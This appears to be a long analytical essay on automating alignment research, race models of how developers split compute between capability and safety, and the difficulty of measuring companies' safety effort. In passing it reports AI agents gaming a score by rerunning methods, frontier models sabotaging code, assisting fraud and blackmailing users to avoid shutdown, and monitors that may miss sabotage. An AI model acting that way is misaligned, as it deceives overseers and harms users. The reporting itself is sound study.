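Anthropic's next experiment was closer to the everyday work of a safety team. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten common faults in small downloadable models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks and power seeking. For each fault, four other agents first surveyed the published research. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each attempt used about half an hour of training on one chip.

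Before each attempt, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method. A monitoring model compared the paper with the code and rejected anything that copied a stronger model or used test questions. A separate program then measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed on each benchmark:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (100% − old score)

A model that goes from 40% to 91% on a benchmark has closed 85% of the gap to 100%. The program averaged the share closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which drops more than an ordinary average when a method does poorly on one benchmark. If the shares are 80%, 80% and 10%, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%.

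The best methods reduced all ten faults and beat the untrained models on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in technical safety research. The agents beat the best of these ideas in 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour for each agent, the longest run cost $960 in model use, not counting the chips for training.

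This comparison favors the agents more than it appears to. The humans had up to eight hours to devise a method and could not improve it after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and the human ideas closed 20%, but the 20% is an average over six researchers. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues see the result as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the tests and refining what the agents find.

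Along with the improvements, the chosen methods seem to have harmed general ability. The team disqualified any method that clearly did so, but with samples this small the check could miss a drop of 11 points or more. All ten of the chosen methods lowered the score on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but all ten together are hard to dismiss as chance. Customers would notice the larger drops, so this looks like another case of the alignment tax.

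### Results on a production model

Chen and colleagues had more success with a production model in August. They used Claude Sonnet 5 to work on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, and it had to reduce all ten faults together. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

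This is the most encouraging result so far for a developer short on time. If it holds up, a small team could get most of the benefit of a leading company's alignment training in a weekend. Anthropic has published the software for running the agents, but the main experiments used much smaller models.

There are several reasons to expect somewhat less. Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of automated audit that produced the 65%, while Anthropic's own training presumably aimed at many things the audit doesn't measure. The early version of Opus 4.8 had already been trained on some alignment-related data. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers now produce much of a model's ability.

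### Work that has to wait

Wen and colleagues write that thousands of agents in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. They ran nine agents, and there are reasons to doubt that thousands would be hundreds of times faster than nine.

Years of research may be hard to make up quickly because ideas build on each other. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a run on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, the share of the gap closed fell from 23% to 17%. Removing the survey of published research cut it from 29% to 21%. These were single runs, so the figures are only suggestive. But 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy came from one technique in a 2023 paper, and the deception tests they trained against came from the 2025 MASK benchmark. The agents could work so quickly partly because people had already spent years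 producing those methods and tests.

They can produce less familiar ideas when required to. When the team accepted only methods that a judge model considered novel, the novelty score of the winning method for sycophancy rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. That method then did worse in the final audit. A similar run on power seeking did much better, so novelty can help, but not reliably.

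Some faults also can't be studied until a model is capable enough to have them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as agents, among other failures. A year earlier, related experiments had found models that would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Nobody could have tested for most of this in a model that only answered questions. Chen and colleagues say their own method has a similar limit, because its agents have no score to improve when a new or rare fault lacks a benchmark.

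Compute can shorten the search for rare faults, up to a point. A developer needs to run about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000. If each task takes an agent two days, that is 60,000 days of work. A thousand agents would finish in two months and 10,000 in six days, at a cost of about $5.8 million if each agent costs $4 an hour. A large developer could easily afford that. But the search would take at least two days however many agents ran it, and simulated tasks aren't the same as tasks from real customers, particularly when the model can often tell the difference.

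Finally, someone trustworthy has to check the results. In the August study, an Opus 4.8 monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those 39, the agent reran the same method to get a higher score by chance. The monitor was the same model as the agents it was checking, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. AISI warns of a similar limit in its own tests for sabotage, which might not currently catch a sophisticated model that sabotages work only when confident of success.

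For now, people can still do the checking. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding the agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them, though they expect that to change as the ideas become stranger. Checking also requires people who know what a good test looks like. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting a benchmark. A developer with two or three safety staff would struggle to do such checks for every fault that matters, however many agents it could run.

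A formula from computer science, Amdahl's law, gives a sense of how much these delays matter. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research programme takes five years: three years of devising and running experiments, one year of building tests, and one year of observing real use and checking the results. The experiments take up 60% of the time, so p is 0.6. If AI makes them 100 times faster, the whole programme still takes about two years, which is about 2.5 times faster than before. Making the experiments 1,000 times faster would save less than another two weeks.

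### Speeding up every step

The natural reply is that AI will speed up the slow parts too. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents that Anthropic built in 2025 for other parts of the work. They uncovered hidden goals in test models, built new safety evaluations and flagged worrying behaviour, and Anthropic used them to help audit Claude 4. Petri already generates its own scenarios. If agents also made the year of test-building in the example ten times faster, the five-year programme would take less than 14 months, 12 of them spent observing and checking.

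Agents might eventually help with the checking too, which is partly why Anthropic chose to study weak teachers and strong students. A method that worked generally could train agents to judge research that no simple score can measure. A method that scores 0.47 on coding is some way from that, and people would still have to decide whether to trust the agents.

A more serious objection is that the same agents speed up capability research, and probably by more. SpaceXAI asked an early version of Grok 4.6 to find ways to produce its own answers faster. In five hours the model tried 297 changes, discarded those that brought no measurable gain, and proposed seven. Three are now in use and have increased the speed of writing answers by 1.5% and of processing prompts by 3.1%. Timing the model could confirm these modest gains immediately, but there is no equivalent test of whether a model is honest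 when nobody is observing it.

Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only half an hour of training and a fixed set of tests. Harder faults may show up only over days of work and after many long runs, so Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability as both become automated. Alignment could instead improve faster if capability research ran short of chips, because the alignment experiments published so far needed very few. A developer would then still have to choose to use its chips for safety, and having plenty of compute doesn't guarantee that it will.

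Faster capability research also means the frontier moves further during any fixed delay. Suppose a developer needs six months to observe a new model in use and check what it has learned. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the frontier moves 7 points in that time. If capability improves twice as fast, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic on well-specified tasks, the frontier moves 14 points, and by the end of the check the model is as far behind as it would previously have been after a year.

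## How competition divides compute between capability and safety

Even a developer with plenty of compute watches its rivals when deciding how much to use for safety. Several researchers have modeled this choice mathematically. Their models can help show what would have to be true for extra compute to make a race safer. They can't predict what a company will do, because nobody knows the right numbers to put into them.

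### Winning by skipping precautions

The best-known early model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), describes several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution reduces a team's chances. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

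If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each settles on

s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Here n is the number of teams and μ is the top of the range of capabilities. The enmity e is 0 if the teams don't mind who wins and 1 if they think a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% risk of disaster. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

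If two teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because the stronger team takes only the precautions it can take without falling behind. Compute could make this race safer only by giving one team a longer lead.

By contrast, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release. In its model, two firms keep choosing how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, and both are in danger whenever either is past the threshold. The firms race forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high enough.

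By contrast, the size of a shared disaster makes no difference in Tan's race, because a developer that waits and loses gets almost nothing and suffers the disaster anyway. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep adjusting their speed, so each can hold back for as long as the other does. This probably explains much of why the two results differ.

### When cheap compute makes a race safer

In none of these models can a developer buy safety with compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, allow for that. Each of their developers buys compute and divides it between performance, p, and safety, s:

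p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of compute used for performance and safety, and A and B measure the developer's productivity. The exponents α and β set how fast safety and performance grow with compute. With an exponent of 0.5, quadrupling the compute doubles the result. θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one.

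A developer's chance of winning the prize equals its share of total performance. In the basic version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, which cancels the prize and imposes a loss on every developer. Each developer therefore pays for its own safety work, while its rivals share the benefit.

Doubling both capability and safety compute multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and the developer starts with a 90% chance of avoiding one, that chance rises to 91.5% when θ is 0.5, stays the same when θ is 1, and falls to 88.3% when θ is 1.5.

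The same logic supports the paper's first claim, that when developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. The paper's introduction reverses this condition, but the derivation and graphs support this version. If θ is below α/β, cheaper compute makes the race safer, because the extra compute improves safety through research more than it reduces safety by increasing capability.

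Jensen and colleagues cite earlier research in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew. This is some evidence that safety can benefit from scale, but giving fewer harmful answers is very different from avoiding a catastrophe. No one seems to have estimated θ for frontier models.

The same analysis also covers a government or cloud company subsidising one developer's compute. A large enough subsidy can make the chance of disaster arbitrarily small, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can focus on safety. A smaller subsidy may do harm. If one developer is better at producing performance and θ is fairly high, helping that developer is safer than helping its rival, because a wider gap takes some pressure off the leader. When θ is very high, giving no subsidy was safer than helping either.

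Jensen and colleagues found that helping the more cautious developer, meaning the one that believes safety is harder to achieve, is reliably better than helping its rival only when both of two conditions hold. The developers must disagree by a lot about how hard safety is, and only the winner must be able to cause a disaster. When the difference in caution is small, helping the more cautious developer often reduces safety.

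These claims come from solving the model for many combinations of numbers, so they aren't proofs. The result about very large subsidies also assumes a prize of fixed size, whereas a real company with no serious competitors could still earn more by making its AI more capable.

### Three labs in a race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, follows three identical labs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute between capability research, x, safety research, s, and serving customers, i:

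x + s + i = 1

At the start, the labs use 50% of their compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. They then take 18 months to reach the end, with a 75% risk of a catastrophe such as losing control of an AI. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the 5%. These figures are illustrative, and the 75% risk is far above most researchers' estimates.

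Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½ √(s / 0.05))

The first term in the brackets represents what a lab learns without setting compute aside, for instance by studying models already in use. The second term represents what it learns from the compute it gives to safety research. At a safety share of 5%, the bracket equals 1. If a lab quadruples the share to 20%, the square root is 2 and the bracket equals 1.5, so the lab learns only 1.5 times as fast. At 25%, it learns 1.6 times as fast.

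Knowledge then reduces the danger, or hazard, at each moment:

hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and k is the danger of training a more capable one. Both rise with capability. A year of safety research at the 5% share adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies all later hazards by e^(−1.03), or 0.36. A slower lab has therefore done more safety research when it reaches each dangerous level, but it also spends longer there. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the risk of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% risk corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

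In the model, three labs compete for a prize that makes up half of everything at stake, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. It will accept another month's delay only if that lowers H by 0.083, measured as if all three labs slowed down together. Three labs acting as one would accept the same delay for a reduction of 0.0025. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to put 50% of their compute into capability research, so the result isn't evidence of whether real companies race that hard.

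Gan then imposed higher safety shares on all three labs:

| Safety share | Capability research when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4.1% |

Multiplying safety's share of compute by five lowers the risk from 75% to 54%. Because the risk is lower, the labs race faster, until capability research takes all the compute not spent on safety and none is left to serve customers. Most of the remaining risk would exist even without the faster race. If the labs had kept capability research at 50%, the risk would be about 46% according to Gan's equations, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the improvement.

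The gap between 54% and 4% comes mostly from how much the common rule slows the labs. With the safety share at 5%, the rule cuts capability research to 0.06% of compute and lengthens the timeline from 18 months to 69. If the rule may delay the labs by no more than 12 months, the lowest risk it can achieve is 47%. The very low figures in the last column come from nearly halting capability research for almost six years.

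The risk also rises with the number of labs racing, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four, even though each lab has the same compute and does the same share of safety research. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so cooperation still helps, but much less.

Gan suggests that the race would end if every lab published its capability findings at once, because no lab could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, however, companies publish late and keep many findings private. Tan proposes making whoever causes a disaster pay for it, or sharing out the winner's prize.

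### The share of compute and the amount

In Gan's model, safety knowledge depends on the share of compute that goes to safety but not the amount, so a lab with ten times as much compute and the same safety share learns no faster. The model therefore excludes by assumption much of what people mean when they say that compute can replace safety research, and it can't be used as evidence against that claim. Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold has the same limitation because it rises at the same rate whatever the firms do.

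Suppose instead that the second half of the learning grows with the square root of the compute used for safety. A lab with a 5% safety share and four times the compute then learns as fast as a lab with a 20% share and the original compute. The table gives the risk of catastrophe when every lab has the compute shown, Gan's other numbers stay the same, and the labs don't change speed in response.

| Compute at each lab | Learning depends on the share | Learning depends on the amount |
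|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 59% |
| Four times as much, same shares | 87% | 63% |
| Four times as much, capability research no larger than before | 75% | 28% |

The changes down each column matter more than the levels, because Gan would presumably have recalibrated the second version to start at 75% too. More compute, divided in the same shares, makes things worse in both columns. It speeds up both safety and capability research, so the labs reach the end in 11 months instead of 18 and have less time for the kind of learning that depends on experience.

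When learning depends on the amount of compute spent on safety, extra compute greatly reduces the risk if the labs don't use it to go faster. It can then replace a higher safety share. But the race gives each lab a reason to use the extra compute for speed.

This result depends on safety and capability research both having square-root returns. If safety research gained much more from compute than capability research did, a lab could keep the same compute split and still become safer as it grew. Automating safety research might have that effect, though it would speed up capability research too. Jensen and colleagues' condition depends on a similar comparison.

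A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), models a single lab under a regulator and includes a version in which safety learning does scale with compute. This barely changes the ranking of the rules for dividing compute. The paper is mainly about where extra safety compute should come from. Moving a unit of compute to safety from capability research lowers the hazard 25% more than moving one from customers, because it also slows the lab down, but customers then wait longer for better models. Gan finds that the compute should come from capability research if that research already uses more than 64% of the total.

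The timing of safety research also affects the risk. Giving safety a constant share of about 15% of compute cuts the risk from 75% to 58%. For the same total loss of service to customers, starting with more than a third of compute in safety research and reducing the share later cuts it to 51%. Knowledge gained early protects every later model, which counts against a plan to build capability first and catch up on safety afterwards.

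### Promises to pause

A developer can also try to slow the race by itself. In Gan's model, if one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Gan emphasises that this is only 27% of what a common rule would achieve, but 18 percentage points is still a large reduction for one lab to bring about. However, that lab's chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1%. Gan doubts that voluntary promises to go slower would last, and expects no slowdown from the White House Accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed.

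Some leading developers had promised to pause development if their models came close to specified danger thresholds. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the panel accused them of "moving the goalposts". Several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, so their view of how much harm the changes did partly reflects their outlook, but it is easier to establish whether a company's policy still contains a promise to pause.

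In February, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, regardless of what its rivals did. An obvious motive, judging by the models, is that a company keeping such a promise could lose its position while rivals carried on. Gan attributes this objection, that a lab that slows down may lose its commercial lead, to people inside the industry, citing a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei also argued in the essay for slowing the frontier and using the time gained for safety research. The essay came seven months after the change, so it is better evidence of Amodei's general position than of why Anthropic rewrote its policy.

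Four competitors have retreated from similar promises, as you would expect if the race models are roughly right. This is weak evidence for the models, because a company might also drop a threshold it now considers badly drawn, or decide that its safeguards make a pause unnecessary. The promises were also about stopping, so a company can withdraw one without moving any compute away from safety research.

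Anthropic's position drew a public attack on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the organisers also accuse Anthropic of weakening its safety policy with the February change and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

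*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The signatories include safety researchers, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People with such different views can't all want the same thing from Anthropic. Investors seem to have been unmoved, since the share sale raised a record sum of more than $81 billion.

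The statement describes Anthropic's rivals as racing too, but singles out Anthropic because the company presents itself as a safety company. It doesn't cover how much safety research Anthropic does, and a company could do more safety research than any competitor and still deserve the criticism for racing.

One defence of such a company is that somebody will build the most powerful AI anyway, so it should be a careful developer. Jensen and colleagues' results give this some support if the careful developer is much more cautious than its rivals and only the winner can cause a disaster. Gan's results count against it, because adding a third lab to a two-lab race raises the risk from 53% to 75%. However, all the labs in Gan's model are equally careful, so it can't show how much more careful the third lab would have to be to offset the risk it adds by joining.

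## Counting safety staff, money, compute and papers

Gan assumes that each of three labs starts with 5% of its compute devoted to safety research. To replace that assumption with a measured figure, an outsider would need to know how a company divides its chips among its researchers. Outsiders can count only safety staff, money in published accounts, occasional promises of compute, and papers. A developer can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

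### Who counts as safety staff

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%, according to Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives these figures and notes that Olson doesn't disclose her method or define a safety job.

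That definition is hard to apply with any method of counting. Searches of professional profiles rely on job titles, and many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have the title "member of technical staff", which doesn't show whether they work on safety. Author lists identify people by what they work on, but they include students and outside collaborators and leave out engineers who build safeguards and never write a paper. Neither method works well for people who spend one day a week on safety.

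Asking the companies hasn't worked much better. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked developers how many full-time technical staff each of their safety teams had. Five companies returned the survey, but only Zhipu gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers. These are safeguards, so Zhipu may have nobody doing alignment research full time. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects without saying how many people worked on them, and Anthropic named several teams "and more".

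| Developer | Safety staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 200 | Mentat's summary of Olson's count |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind together | about 170 | What remains of Olson's total |
| xAI | 2–3 | Reports that Mentat cites |
| Zhipu | 10 or more | The company's survey answer |

The number of safety staff at a company can easily vary several-fold depending on which roles are counted. Suppose a developer with 4,000 employees has 60 people in alignment research, 40 testing for dangerous capabilities, 150 working on safeguards and abusive accounts, and 50 in policy and governance. Its safety staff make up 1.5% of the company if only alignment researchers are counted and 7.5% if all four groups are.

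Hiring salespeople lowers the share of staff who work on safety, even if no one leaves safety work. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Mentat mentions a report that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If it did so while keeping the same 200 safety staff, their share of the company would fall by almost half. Comparing safety staff with research staff alone would avoid this problem, if companies published the number of research staff.

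Job advertisements are easier to track over time, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of those from Anthropic and OpenAI. These advertisements show what a company wants to do next. But one advertisement may cover ten jobs, and a burst of advertisements for safety researchers may mean only that the company is replacing researchers who left.

A headcount also gives everyone equal weight. Fortune (2024) named eight people, including the co-founder John Schulman, who had left OpenAI after the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike resigned in May 2024. The two had led the company's best-known alignment team. People familiar with the team thought Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to get it computing power, so the team lost far more than one person's work when he left.

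### Company accounts

Companies that sell shares to the public have to publish their accounts, and two developers did so in 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, gives the company's legal purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". Anthropic has to balance this purpose against its shareholders' financial interests, but the purpose doesn't commit it to a particular safety budget.

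*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of compute. Mowshowitz's ten main points about the filing include no figure for safety spending. If someone guessed safety's share of those commitments and was off by one percentage point, the error would be about $8 billion.

Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because the company wants to sound normal to investors. Anthropic has good reason to emphasise the same sacrifices when it recruits researchers or talks to governments. So a prospectus may understate how much a company does for safety, while its other publications may overstate it.

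SpaceX's prospectus, from earlier in the year, is even harder to use because the company also builds rockets, runs satellites and owns a social network. Journalists took figures from it such as Anthropic's rent, the AI business's losses and the reserve for lawsuits. The reserve is the closest of these to a safety figure, but it pays for harm after it has happened, and a company that spent more on prevention might need a smaller one.

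Neither company was obliged to report safety spending separately. American accounting rules require companies to disclose their total research and development spending but have no category for safety. A voluntary figure would depend on how the company classified work such as training on human feedback, which makes a model both safer and easier to sell. OpenAI's accounts will take longer to appear because it decided in September to delay its own share sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

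Safety spending is also hard to work out from outside estimates of a company's total spending. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's total spending for 2025 at $9.7 billion, based on press reports that the company projected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion. About $4.1 billion of that spending, or 42%, went to training models. Epoch AI couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses, and estimating the cost of safety staff would require a further breakdown.

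Companies do announce what they give to outside researchers. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research run by the British government's AI Security Institute. That is 0.015% of the $50 billion that, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president said the company would spend on compute in 2026. This percentage understates OpenAI's spending on safety because it leaves out the research the company does itself. Counting the non-profit OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment could overstate it, because that money is for both curing diseases and "AI resilience", and the foundation hasn't promised any particular part of it to alignment.

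### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety. It set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Leike, to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It said it would spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then on the problem over four years.

Ten months later, about half a dozen people familiar with the team said it had never received anything close to that amount (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Its compute came from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter, and they routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. The team published an experiment on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

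Most of Kahn's sources said that the team's compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said that the team had been short of compute from the start. The sources were anonymous, but Leike made the same complaint publicly when he resigned, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work.

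OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. It later told US senators that it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the whole company, and that it was keeping the promise. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, partly because the promise was vague. According to one of Kahn's sources, the team never learned whether it meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 and still been keeping the promise.

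The promise was also much smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and its planned spending for 2026 was again triple the previous year's. The table sets the 2023 capacity at 100 units and assumes it tripled every year.

| Year | Total compute | Share if safety gets 20 units a year | Share if safety gets 5 units a year |
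|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 2026 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Even on the generous reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise in 2026 with less than 1% of its compute, so it is wrong to describe the pledge as a fifth of the company's compute. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because "secured" could include chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The company may also be giving safety far more compute than it promised.

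### A falling share and a rising amount

A fast-growing company can expand its safety research while devoting a smaller share of its resources to it. If Birch, the cautious lab, triples its research compute in a year and halves the share that goes to safety, its safety compute still grows by 50%.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute (units) | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Safety share | 20% | 10% |
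| Safety compute (units) | 200 | 300 |
| Capability compute (units) | 800 | 2,700 |

Birch increased its safety compute by 50%, but safety's share of its total compute halved, so a critic could fairly accuse it of halving its commitment to safety. The amount shows how many experiments Birch's safety researchers can run. The share is more useful for judging how much capability research Birch is willing to give up for safety. The best guide to its current priorities is how it divided the compute it has just added, and only 100 of those 2,000 units (5%) went to safety.

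Whether safety research is keeping up depends on how fast it is growing compared with capability research. Birch's safety compute grew 1.5-fold and its capability compute 3.4-fold. If both kinds of research have square-root returns, as in the variation on Gan's model, safety research now moves 22% faster and capability research 84% faster. Birch therefore learns more about safety each month than before, but has less time before each new level of capability arrives.

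The amount of compute also matters when comparing companies. If Alder has 10,000 units and gives 4% to safety, its safety researchers have 400 units, more than Birch's have. In this sense, a lot of compute can make up for a low safety share if the researchers are equally good and managers let them use the chips. But Alder also has 9,600 units for making its models more capable, and those models may need more safety research than Birch's.

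In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Unlike OpenAI's pledge, this minimum would grow with a company's research budget. A third of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 is about $1.7 billion.

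A safety team might struggle to spend so much at first. Anthropic's trial with nine copies of Claude cost $18,000, and a team of 25 people can supervise a limited number of experiments. But the proposal covers the whole budget, so a company could spend part of the third on hiring. A more awkward problem is that a minimum share would give companies a reason to relabel ordinary product work as safety, and an auditor would need a clear definition to stop them.

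Companies can also make safety's share of their resources look larger by dividing by a smaller total. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, or about $480 million. If OpenAI had spent $100 million on compute for safety research that year, it could have described this as about a fifth of what it spent on final training runs, or as 2% of its spending on research compute. The share of its spending on all compute would have been smaller still, because that total includes the compute used to answer customers' questions.

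Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how five of the largest developers divide their chips among research, training and inference (running finished models). Safety work falls under all three, because alignment experiments count as research, safety training as training, and classifiers as inference. Outsiders would need the companies' help to separate it out, and companies have become less open. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in what they disclose about compute.

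### Counting papers

Published research is easier to count than staff, money or compute. The Future of Life Institute has extended a list that Zach Stein-Perlman compiled for AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices. The list covers research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 31 May | Total |
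|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the top three companies and the rest is too wide to be a counting artifact. Differences within the top three are less reliable. Google DeepMind published seven papers in the first five months of 2026, a pace of about 17 a year, compared with nine in all of 2025. With numbers this small, a few papers finished a month earlier or later can reverse a trend.

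A company with a zero may still do safety work. The list excludes model cards, so it leaves out the tests xAI publishes there. Zhipu's safety team works on the company's products, and such work rarely leads to a paper.

Counts of safety papers vary with what the compiler includes. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, by the American think tank IAPS, analyses 61 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The version of the study that Stein-Perlman posted on LessWrong has 80 for the same companies and period. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) uses a much broader definition and counts 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 12% of the papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities since 2020.

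Secrecy makes the share of a company's papers that are about safety nearly useless as a measure of how much of its work is on safety. Leading developers publish few of the methods that make their best models more capable but share their safety research much more freely, so safety looks like a larger part of their work than it is. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share.

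Paper counts also depend on where and how a company publishes. Anthropic puts many of its results only on a blog for alignment research, so a count of conference papers would miss them. It described the trial with nine copies of Claude in both a technical paper and a more general article, so a careless count could include it twice. Another company might put a year's work into a single long report, which would count as one result.

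Publicity affects what researchers write up. A paper about a model that blackmails its user attracts reporters and job applicants, while months spent fixing a monitoring system may produce nothing publishable. Staff numbers and paper counts don't match for much the same reason. In 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together published 29 of the papers on the list and OpenAI published nine, although Olson later counted more safety staff at OpenAI than at the other two combined. OpenAI's staff may publish less of their work, or Olson may have counted more of them as safety staff.

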